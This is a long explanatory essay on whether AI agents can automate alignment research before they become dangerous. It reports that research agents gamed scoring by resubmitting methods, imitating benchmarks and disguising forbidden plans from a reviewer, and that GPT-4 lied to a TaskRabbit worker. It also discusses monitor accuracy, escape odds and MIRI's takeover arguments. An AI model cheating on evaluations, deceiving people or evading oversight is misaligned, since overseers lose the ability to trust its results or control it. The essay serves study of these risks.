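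The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the model trained with the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and a selected method still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits of up to five turns, the trained models did better in almost every case.

A model can beat an untrained one without improving much. Chen and colleagues did separate runs on agreeing with users' mistakes to find out which parts of the set-up mattered. The complete set-up closed 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another, which is real progress for two days' work but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

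### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose training methods. All 28 had published on these failures, and they had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

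However, the people wrote down methods for someone else to implement and never saw the results. They had no chance to revise their ideas, whereas an agent could find out that a method had failed and fix it. This mattered a lot, because on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the check for damaged abilities and scored above zero. An experienced researcher who saw that result would usually reduce the amount of training and try again.

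The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of about two points, the best score would still be around five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does show that agents can produce a good method within a working day, with the model costing about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid people.

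The finding that human ideas didn't help the agents came from a fairer test. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 that did not. An agent given a human idea had to implement it first but could later abandon it. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points made a large difference. The most likely explanation is that these ten failures already have well-known remedies. For agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach from an earlier paper, and for power seeking, 95% did. If a standard remedy works, an agent that has just read a survey of the literature can find and tune it without a senior colleague's suggestion. When Chen and colleagues forced agents to be more original on two of the failures, the scores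 were as good or better, but in the audits one method did much better and the other did worse.

### Cheating, and the monitor that looked for it

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark or worded a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods they reported.

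The 2.4% is a minimum, because it counts only what the monitor caught. The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta and several universities, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well such monitors work. They collected 169 long records of AI research in which an agent had cheated, including 128 where the researchers had inserted the cheating themselves, and asked models to identify the exact commands responsible. Half of the records contained only one such command among hundreds of honest ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. Noticing that something is wrong with a run is easier than finding the exact command, so Chen and colleagues' monitor may have done better than this score suggests.

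### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of Leike's plan to align each model with help from the previous one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data meant to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by Epoch AI's index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in the automated audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples.

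The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began work. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the audits that Chen and colleagues used to compare the two models, while Anthropic's training had many other aims. The audits covered ten failures that people already knew how to look for. The greater danger in a successor is a failure that nobody has thought to measure, which would leave an agent with no score to improve.

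### Choosing the next experiment

In both of these studies, the agents may have succeeded by running many experiments that each needed little compute, rather than by choosing good ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the choice of experiments separately. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent, Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resistant to hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single chip.

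Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for the same quality of result. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2.

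GPT-4's estimated multiplier was 0.03, meaning that an expert would need a little over an hour of computing time to match what GPT-4 achieved in 40 hours. Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used for their agents, scored 0.84. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person's. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

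Progress in the quality of models' final solutions, regardless of computing time, has not accelerated in the same way. It has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much quicker at reaching the expert's level, but their progress beyond it has been slower.

Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was larger than the normal variation between runs. The strongest human experts measured that variation first and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. In alignment research, skipping this check can lead people to believe that a safety method works when it does nothing.

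Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. This may reflect the tasks more than the models, since the human experts' solutions contained no new components either. 72% of the experts' solutions combined known components in a new way, as did most of the better AI solutions.

The tasks all had a clear score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few for statistical significance, and the experts had known the scoring method, so their performance might have fallen as much without it. But both models had to guess what counted as success and build their own tests for it, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

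### Deciding what to measure

Wen and colleagues argued that if agents can find methods for any problem that has a good metric, the hard part of alignment research becomes designing the metrics. So far, agents have been poor at designing them.

Li and colleagues asked an agent built on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to create benchmarks that test research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks with instructions and grading rules, watched other models attempt them and revised the tasks over ten rounds. A judging model rejected any version that was invalid, impossible or useless, to keep the agent from making the benchmark hard by making it unfair. Some runs had no human help. In others, a person supplied either one sentence about what to test or a detailed specification with selected source material.

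Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the revisions, then attempted the best version from each run. A lower score means a harder benchmark:

| Benchmark | Human direction | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether a reply resolves a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Judging whether a reply resolves a reviewer's criticism | Detailed | 65.9 |
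| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | Detailed | 84.4 |

A benchmark on which models already score 98 provides little information about them. Detailed direction helped on both topics, more than a single sentence of direction did. On another benchmark, about finding bugs that spoil a training run unnoticed, the agent stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues continued from that point both with and without three concrete instructions from a person, such as using complete files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark's score on the benchmark fell to 64.2 with the instructions and ended at 88.1 without them.

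Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role in forming ideas. The evidence for this is fairly weak because only one run had no human help. The agent in that run also picked its own topic, which may explain some of the difference. The detailed specification came with better source material, which might account for part of its effect. Muse Spark 1.1 may not be the best model for this work, and Li and colleagues expect people to be needed less as models improve.

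*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, one of which was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

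These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding about human ideas, because the researchers in that study only suggested ways to improve existing scores, while Li and colleagues' helpers said what the score should measure.

Models are also weak at judging which alignment projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers felt strongly, which should have made the task easier.

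### Where the usefulness threshold was crossed

By April 2026, models were capable enough to be useful for one kind of alignment research, experiments with a score that people trust. Agents built on Opus 4.6 chose the methods, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking of them. People also spent time building the datasets and closing loopholes in the scoring, which neither study's hourly figures include.

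GPT-4 was not capable enough even for this kind of work. It failed on the newest machine-learning tasks, and an agent that needs more than 30 times as much computing power as an expert would use up a team's budget before it saved much time.

How much these agents speed up alignment research as a whole depends on how much of it can be scored. If a team spends a quarter of its hours on problems like these and agents take over all of that work, the team's output rises by a third. To gain more, people would have to make more of their questions measurable, and Leike thinks most alignment research isn't very crisp.

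No experiment has shown a model reaching the threshold for conceptual research. The closest test is another of METR's new tasks, in which models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. If an assistant can't tell a good argument from a bad one, the researcher has to do all the checking.

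## Whether a model becomes dangerous before it becomes useful

The agents that found new training methods in 2026 worked on problems that people had already defined and scored. Leike's plan eventually needs a model that can also do the unscored parts of alignment research, including the conceptual work. The plan's best-known critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, think a model that capable would already be dangerous. People who expect models to become useful before they become dangerous disagree with them about how much the model has to achieve, whether it can do research without pursuing goals of its own, and how fast models will improve.

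### MIRI's argument

Yudkowsky has long held that an AI smart enough to help with alignment would also be smart enough to turn against its makers. Critics complain that he has never properly explained why, but MIRI's other writing gives a good part of the reasoning. The main claim on this point in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

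Any long project runs into unexpected problems, so to finish one, a system has to foresee obstacles, get around them, and keep going when a plan fails. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that always plays to win and makes a new plan whenever its opponent spoils the old one. Stockfish has no human-like desires or emotions, and MIRI doesn't think a dangerous AI would need them either.

If a system like this pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles, because it is less likely to reach that goal if they succeed. The abilities that let it do a year of research would also help it get past them. MIRI argues that behavior that looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another, and therefore doubts that developers could remove the dangerous part of such a system and keep the useful part.

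Alignment research adds a danger that chemistry research, for example, would not, because the system has to become an expert on how AIs go wrong. According to a 2025 version of the argument, it would apply this expertise to itself. People's instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, and the system can't ask about every one, so it has to get good at reconciling competing aims. That skill would also help it work out its own aims. People would then have it spend the equivalent of years thinking about the motives of AI systems. If its goals differed from theirs, it would almost certainly notice, so developers could not rely on its ignorance for safety.

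On this view, a model that could solve alignment but could not successfully rebel is barely possible. Even if one could exist, developers would probably overshoot, because they would have to stop at just the right level of ability with crude tools while racing one another.

Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares alignment research to the development of neural networks, which researchers built for decades with a function called the sigmoid before they found that a simpler one, the ReLU, worked much better. He expects people to make their "first critical try" at alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will have had time to discover the simple methods that work.

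MIRI argues that there is a first critical try because observing a model that has no real chance to take over reveals little about one that does. MIRI compares this to deciding whether to give somebody a great deal of power. Watching how they use power in a board game doesn't help, because they know it is a game and that you are watching. Leike's plan of aligning each model with help from the previous one would eventually reach a model that could take over, and all the evidence by then would come from models that couldn't.

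Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes people who believe that AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment by themselves. As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought people shouldn't even attempt the problem at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

### Research without long-term goals

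MIRI's argument is strongest for a system that completes a long project alone. It applies less clearly to the kind of model Leike described to Filan, which would suggest experiments over a few thousand tokens and then stop. The argument could still apply if a program runs such a model on one small task after another for months. If the program and model together get around every obstacle, the combination is goal-oriented in MIRI's sense, even though no single answer is. But people can read and change the instructions that pass from one task to the next, which is much easier than finding and changing a goal inside a neural network.

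Filan's list of worrying requirements for an automated researcher included creativity. Leike told him that AI was already more creative than people on average, because a model is trained on the whole range of human writing and can draw on all of it. If he is right, models gained at least one capability on the list without becoming dangerous. However, producing variety is different from having good new ideas, which Demski could not get from the models of 2023.

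Leike also thought that AI had developed in a fortunate order. A few years earlier, he told Wiblin, the likely route to general intelligence had seemed to be training agents by trial and error on a large collection of games. Such agents might have become very good at winning without learning much about language or what people care about. Language models learned about both first, and developers can change their behaviour with fairly little extra data. Wiblin pointed out that a model may know what people want and still not care. Leike agreed that getting models to care was the main problem, but thought it helped a great deal that they already understood what people want.

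In an early exchange about AI systems that would only answer questions, Yudkowsky wrote that getting an AI to understand human language was a very hard problem. Language models now understand it well, and did so long before they could threaten anyone's survival. One alignment researcher, who expects models to become useful before they become dangerous, takes this as evidence against the intuitions behind Yudkowsky's view.

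Chatbots do seem harmless, but MIRI thinks this is because they are bad at long tasks. It notes that people who find ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also tend to find it bad at tasks such as writing a series of books with lots of foreshadowing, and it thinks these are two descriptions of the same weakness. If so, models should become more goal-oriented as they get better at long tasks. MIRI says this had already begun with o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that planned further ahead and was more tenacious than earlier ones.

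The research agents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. They can do tasks that take a person many hours, and some of them looked for ways around the scoring, adapting when researchers limited how often they could submit. Nobody had asked for this persistence, which is the kind MIRI describes. But all the cheating that the researchers reported was aimed at the score, and none of it served a purpose beyond the task. The agents working on the ten alignment failures also made progress in separate short sessions without any sign of long-term goals, though only on problems with a score. Neither study tested a project that takes a person months, which is where MIRI expects the trouble to start.

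### What counts as solving alignment

By aligning AI, MIRI means reliably giving a superintelligence the goals its developers intend. Most people who hope for help from AI mean something less demanding. One of them, in replies to the 2025 argument, set out a much weaker requirement. The model must really try to do what people want, even on open-ended tasks they can't easily check, and must not be scheming, but it doesn't have to share human values in full. The first target is also only slightly more capable than the best human experts, since that is enough to take over the research.

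On this view, models well below that level can already help by letting a company put far more work into aligning the model that will eventually take over. The defender conceded that models too weak to rebel could not do all of the safety research, because AI systems that people rely on for everything could, almost by definition, take over if they were misaligned. But weaker models could still do plenty, and the defender thought it reasonably likely that an expert-level model would not scheme against people, perhaps even without any special effort to prevent it.

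The critic was not persuaded, because nobody knows how to put a specific goal into a neural network, weak or strong. Anyone who learned to give even a weak model thoroughly human values would probably understand minds well enough to do the same with a superintelligence. The critic also doubted that partly aligning a model makes it any safer to increase its capabilities. If the critic is right, researchers have no easier version of the problem to solve first.

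Filan had asked Leike a similar question about what problems an automated researcher would have left to solve if people must align it before they can use it. Leike answered that a superintelligence would be harder to align. It would think faster and run at a much larger scale, and people would have to align it for every kind of task instead of just for alignment research. They would also want much more confidence than tests can give, perhaps even mathematical guarantees. He expected the first automated researcher to start by aligning the next model and leave these problems to its successors.

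This answers Filan if the first step is easier, which the critic denies. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped train an early version of Opus 4.8 is mild evidence for Leike, because most of the known failures became less common without anybody understanding minds in the way the critic thinks necessary. But the critic would say that the training changed the model's behaviour on tests and not its goals, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

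The answer also depends on how people expect AI to help. MIRI has written of a "pivotal act", a single action with AI that makes the world much safer, which would take a very powerful system. Carlsmith thinks many smaller actions could make the world safer instead, and cites Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, for the point that no single one has to be decisive. AI could check that important software is secure, watch for AI systems operating without permission, or help countries verify an agreement to slow AI development. Some of these tasks may require less ability than alignment research, and they would make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage.

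The two sides also disagree about what work remains. Alignment may be a large amount of work that any competent researcher can help with, in which case many merely competent models would be very useful. Or it may also require a few insights that no human researcher has come close to. Those models would then finish the rest of the work and get stuck, and the first model able to go further would be smarter than the best human researchers and therefore much more likely to be dangerous. The agents' progress in 2026 does not show which view is right, because researchers had picked problems that already had good metrics or known remedies.

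### Carlsmith's window

Carlsmith calls the period between the two thresholds the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". During this period, the best models are capable enough to improve safety radically, but human precautions keep these models from being able to disempower humanity. He is unsure whether there will be such a period, or how long it would last.

His second condition differs from the danger threshold in two ways. It covers only whether AI could disempower humanity, so a model in his window could still help someone build a biological weapon. It also depends on precautions, not just on the model. A model that could take over a company with poor computer security may be unable to take over one with better security. People can therefore widen the window by improving security, and AI can help them.

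Carlsmith thinks the window could be a particularly good time to slow AI development down, because each extra month would bring a month of radically improved safety research. A pause before the window gives human researchers more time but little help from AI, while a pause after it leaves them working with systems that could disempower everyone. But he doesn't recommend racing to the window and slowing down only at the last moment. People would have good reason to doubt that the slowdown would work, and earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice.

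He names three ways the window might be useless. It might not exist, because models become able to disempower humanity by the time they can help, or earlier. It might be so narrow that developers pass through it almost immediately. Or it might last long enough, but people might fail to get the useful work out of the models. For instance, a model that was secretly seeking power could do good work on AI capabilities while sabotaging safety work.

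Wiblin raised the possibility with Leike that models might be able to do enormous damage before they were much help to Leike's team. Breaking out of a company's computers and then doing something terrible, such as inventing and releasing new bioweapons, might be easier, he said, than aligning AI.

The objection has some force because an escape only has to succeed once. A model that succeeds at 1% of the things it tries would be worthless as a research assistant. But if it could make 100 independent attempts to escape without anyone noticing the failures, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If its developers caught the first failed attempt and shut the model down, the chance would be 1% again. So whether escape is "easier" depends heavily on how closely people are watching.

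Leike took the objection seriously. People can turn off the machines or delete a model while it is in the company's data centre, but once it escapes it could try to sustain itself or build better AI. He said that GPT-4 could not break out or talk an employee into helping it, though future models might. Ordinary security can make escape harder for a while, but eventually, he said, the company would have to show that the model isn't trying to escape. He was "pretty optimistic" that models would provide a lot of useful work before they could escape, but he wanted to measure this instead of guessing.

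Testing is the right way to find out whether models can escape before they are useful, but the tests might show that they can. In that case, the only options left in Leike's plan are better security and a slower pace. People also can't test a model until they have built it, so they need to test often enough that models don't become both useful and able to escape between one test and the next.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect models to become useful before they become dangerous. He thinks any AI able to cause a loss of control could probably also do alignment research at the level of the best humans. Rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem themselves, presumably because they would want successors that shared their goals. So somebody would probably have a model capable of the research for some time before any loss of control.

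The weak point is "eventually", because an AI wouldn't have to solve alignment before taking over. An AI that became superhumanly persuasive well before it was any good at safety research could take over and then need human alignment researchers to work on its successor. Most people in the debate find this unlikely, but it is possible in principle. Carlsmith's argument also concerns only what a model could do if it tried. Some researchers hope to get useful work even from models they don't trust, by limiting what the models can do and checking the results.

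One commenter on Carlsmith's essay complained that its categories describe how people talk about AI more than how future AIs will work. The commenter accepted a single scale of capability as a simplification, but pointed out that safety also depends on other things, including how well a company is run. There's a big difference between the most capable model a company could use safely if it did everything right and the most capable one it will use safely in practice. Each company also has its own limit, and everyone's survival depends on every company staying within its limit. Carlsmith agreed that his framework might be too attached to the existing debate, but defended keeping it simple. The complaint matters for the window because a careful company might be inside it while a careless competitor with the same model is already past it.

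### How fast models would pass through

MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. In Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. MIRI also points out that computer hardware is far faster than the brain and much easier to expand. It thinks AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, but Leike's plan needs a model to stay at that level while it works.

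Language models have improved more slowly than the Go programs did. It took three years to get from GPT-4 to agents that were useful even for research with a clear score. A year or two of warning is much more than the three days in Go. But most of this progress was below the level of human experts, and MIRI's prediction is about what happens near and above that level.

*TasteVal* measured progress near that level for one skill, choosing experiments. Going from half as efficient as the best expert to twice as efficient takes two doublings. At the pace before December 2025, one doubling every 14 months, that would have taken 28 months. At the pace since then, it would take six. The models' final solutions did not start improving faster in the same way, so six months may be too short an estimate for research as a whole. Six months would still be very little time to test a model, decide whether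 to trust it and get years of research out of it.

If progress is at all smooth, the pessimistic view can be tested in advance. If a model must be vastly superhuman at something dangerous, such as persuasion, before it can do useful safety research, then weaker models should already be noticeably dangerous while they are still poor researchers. Seeing this would be good reason to stop relying on Leike's plan. There would be no such warning if capabilities jumped suddenly, which is one reason the two sides argue so much about the speed of progress.

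Much of the disagreement is about when AI begins to speed up its own development. An optimistic critic of Yudkowsky attributes to him the view that an AI could improve itself explosively before it was much good at other kinds of research. The critic's own guess, which he calls naive, is that self-improvement becomes decisive at about the time AI gets better than people at advancing AI. Although he expects models to be "extremely helpful" long before they are frightening, he gives this an even chance of happening before AI has delivered the progress on alignment.

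### Whether assistants speed up AI development more than safety

Even a well-behaved assistant could make things worse by helping people build dangerous models sooner. Leike himself described this danger in the Filan interview. Once a model is good enough to take over much of alignment research, it can also run experiments on making AI training more efficient. Its developer could use the results to train a much more capable model soon afterwards.

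His first reply was that the largest training runs usually take a few months, and people can use the current model in the meantime. How much this helps depends on how productive the model is. Leike hoped that automated alignment researchers would one day do thousands of years' worth of work every week. At that rate, three months would produce more than ten thousand years of research. But if the company's other teams use the same model, they get a similar amount of help, and the next model will be correspondingly more advanced.

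Developers also don't need a new large training run for every improvement. RLHF, for example, improved models a great deal and was only an additional stage of training. Leike himself told Filan that he thought a very fast takeoff was "reasonably likely". He compared it to the programs that learned Go and StarCraft, which sometimes improved a lot from one week to the next. If AI in general improves like that, a delay of a few months won't hold it back much. Leike added that it was an open question how many easy gains in efficiency were left.

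His second reply was that alignment is the smaller field, so the same number of AI researchers would increase its workforce by a larger factor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable. If each field gets 1,000 AI researchers as good as the human ones, alignment has 11 times as many researchers as before and capabilities research has twice as many.

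But companies may not split the AI labour equally. In this example, alignment employs 1 in 11 of the human researchers, or about 9%. It grows faster than the other field only if it gets more than that share of the AI labour, and it falls further behind if it gets less. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power would have been more than enough here. But if Kahn's sources are right, the team got much less. Carlsmith lists too little investment in safety among his main practical worries.

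Carlsmith also worries that AI may learn to automate capabilities research well before it can automate safety research. Progress in capabilities research can more often be measured with a number, which makes it easier to train AI to do the work. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that AI is already helping a good deal with AI development.

However, hard-to-check research is a problem for both fields. Companies also need models to give honest advice on research plans and not to cheat on coding tasks. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because a company that wants to automate its own research, or biology, has to solve many of the same problems as one automating alignment research. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, after AI development has sped up.

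Leike told Wiblin that his team was only trying to make an automated machine-learning researcher trustworthy enough to use, not to build a better one. But the two kinds of work can be hard to separate. Leike helped invent RLHF, which he considered the biggest success of technical AI safety so far. It also gave AI companies a much better product to sell, and he was pleased by how much commercial value it had.

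Some researchers see a similar risk in trying to make models better at the skills alignment research needs. They point out that telling a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers and later led to a generation of more capable reasoning models. A way to make models better at arguments that experiments can't settle might also help AI companies choose better research directions.

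Others think that these effects are small. Teaching a model a nearly extinct language doesn't make it noticeably better at designing neural networks, and the same might be true of teaching it moral philosophy. Companies are also spending so much on general research ability that a few safety researchers can hardly change how fast it improves. On this view, the skills to worry about are those that would help a model take over but that companies aren't trying to improve, such as spotting weaknesses in the measures meant to contain it. A safety researcher who trained a model in those skills could make it noticeably more dangerous.

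If safety research is behind, assistants that speed up both it and the work toward dangerous AI equally will shorten the delay but not remove it. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is ten years away and the methods to make it safe are twelve years away. If assistants make both kinds of work four times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in two and a half years and the safety methods in three, so the gap shrinks from two years to six months. For the safety methods to arrive in time, assistants would have to speed up safety research at least 1.2 times as much as they speed up the work toward dangerous AI (12 divided by 10).

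Safety measures that take a fixed amount of time do worse when AI progress speeds up. If governments need five years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, they would finish in time at the original pace but far too late at the new one. AI might help them draft the treaty, but it can't do much to hurry elections or a vote in parliament. The case against assistants is therefore strongest for people who think safety depends mostly on laws and agreements.

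The main counterargument is that refusing to use AI for safety research would not stop companies from using it for everything else. Carlsmith thinks the worst combination is AI speeding up AI development while safety research still has to wait for a few human experts. Those experts would almost certainly run out of time unless development slowed a great deal. He concedes that the hope of automating safety research may also give an excuse to companies that want to press ahead, or make people complacent about how much they still have to do themselves.

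Both he and Leike think slowing down may still be necessary, even with assistants. Leike told Wiblin that if AI became very powerful before the methods for aligning it were ready, all the leading companies would have to get together and consider slowing down. He wanted researchers to have tried hard by then, so that they could show everyone the evidence. MIRI thinks waiting for such evidence is probably too dangerous, because people may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. It wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence now.

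## Measurements of dangerous ability from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Leike wanted to measure whether models become useful before they become dangerous. Companies and outside testers have been measuring dangerous abilities since before GPT-4's release. Their tests cover three dangers, and a model may pose one without posing the others. A person could misuse a model, for instance to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. A model could act against its developers by escaping their control or undermining their work. Models could also automate AI development, so that much stronger models arrive before anyone has made them safe.

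### ARC's test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave several versions of it to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano. ARC ran GPT-4 in a simple loop on a rented server, where the model could run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The model also had a small amount of money and an account with a language model service. ARC tested whether it could survive and spread without human help by making more money, setting up copies of itself and making itself more robust. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, reports that it could not do these things effectively.

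ARC did not test the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but released it without waiting for the results.

In a famous episode, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not say so and claimed to have a vision impairment. The full account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, makes the episode less impressive. GPT-4's instructions were to hire someone, and they included the TaskRabbit account and a false name. A researcher operated the browser by hand and, when GPT-4 got stuck, wrote in the idea of going back to the worker. The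 final CAPTCHA expired before the agent could submit the worker's answer.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, and telling coherent lies was among the abilities that Leike said would worry him. But giving one plausible excuse in a chat is much easier than deceiving a team of researchers for months.

### Four agents and twelve tasks

ARC's evaluation team later became METR and in December 2023 published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It examined how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability if it can make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve copies of itself, and try another approach when one fails. It does not have to escape from its developer first, because somebody might leak or steal its weights. The worry is that thousands or millions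 of copies could then run for years outside anyone's control.

Three of the four agents used GPT-4 and the fourth used Claude 1.3. Each agent attempted each of the 12 tasks once. The researchers intended the tasks to be easier than real replication, and expected any system that could replicate to solve most or all of them. They overrode the agents' refusals because they were testing ability rather than willingness. They did not otherwise help agents that got stuck.

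| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
| Look up a figure on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1, and 2 partly |
| Install an open language model on a rented server | 0, and 1 partly |
| Seven others, including creating a Bitcoin wallet, fine-tuning a model and a simulated phishing attack | 0 |

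Overall, the agents succeeded in nine of 48 attempts. They often made plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but they could not cope when something went wrong. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended with it stuck in a loop, trying things that didn't work. An agent that had to find a company's new employees made up their names and email addresses. Another wrongly decided that its login details were invalid. In the phishing task, an agent researched a different person with the target's name.

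The agents also had a poor grasp of their own situation. In one task, the Claude agent had to make sure its own program would always restart after a failure. It tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if the program had really been running on that machine.

The tasks that every agent failed include installing an open model on a rented server and fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts, both of which are routine work for an alignment researcher. The weaknesses that kept GPT-4 from replicating itself also made it a poor research agent.

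### How far GPT-4 was from the danger threshold

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate, and thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not fine-tune the models would get close. This inference is sound, because an agent that can't do the easy tasks can't do the harder task of replicating. But an agent that passed all 12 tasks might still have been unable to replicate.

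A better agent built on the same model might have done more, though. An agent using a pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task, while an almost identical agent using the released version completed four. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, goals unrelated to replication. The released version could also read more text at once, so the fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference. The study therefore could not rule out replication by agents with better software or fine-tuned models. It also could not rule out replication by the next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times as much effective computing power, unless developers also tested those models during training.

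GPT-4 was also of limited help to people who wanted to misuse it. OpenAI asked outside testers to research questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, using both GPT-4 and search engines for comparison. The research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI expected this to help people without scientific training most. But the model's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially the longer ones, and the testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. Anyone making a weapon would also have needed materials and a laboratory. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was bad at turning them into working attacks.

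The system card's section on "acceleration" concerns the risk that GPT-4's release would intensify the race between AI companies, not the risk that GPT-4 would do AI research. The second risk was remote in 2023, as GPT-4's failures on recent machine-learning problems showed. GPT-4 was well below the danger threshold on all three counts. It was also below the usefulness threshold, so it could not show which threshold models would reach first.

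### AI research as a danger in itself

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and says what a company must do when a model acquires them. All three count the ability to do AI research as one of these. Their 2025 versions set these thresholds:

| Framework | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | The model can dramatically speed up the growth of AI's effective computing power |
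| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate because of the model | The model can fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost |

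Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report in February.

An automated alignment researcher would be close to these limits by definition. Leike wants a model as good at alignment research as his team at Anthropic, most of whom are presumably well above entry level. Such a model could be slightly further from Google DeepMind's second threshold, since it could in principle be good at alignment research and bad at improving AI. But the difference would be small, because most of an alignment researcher's week is ordinary machine-learning work.

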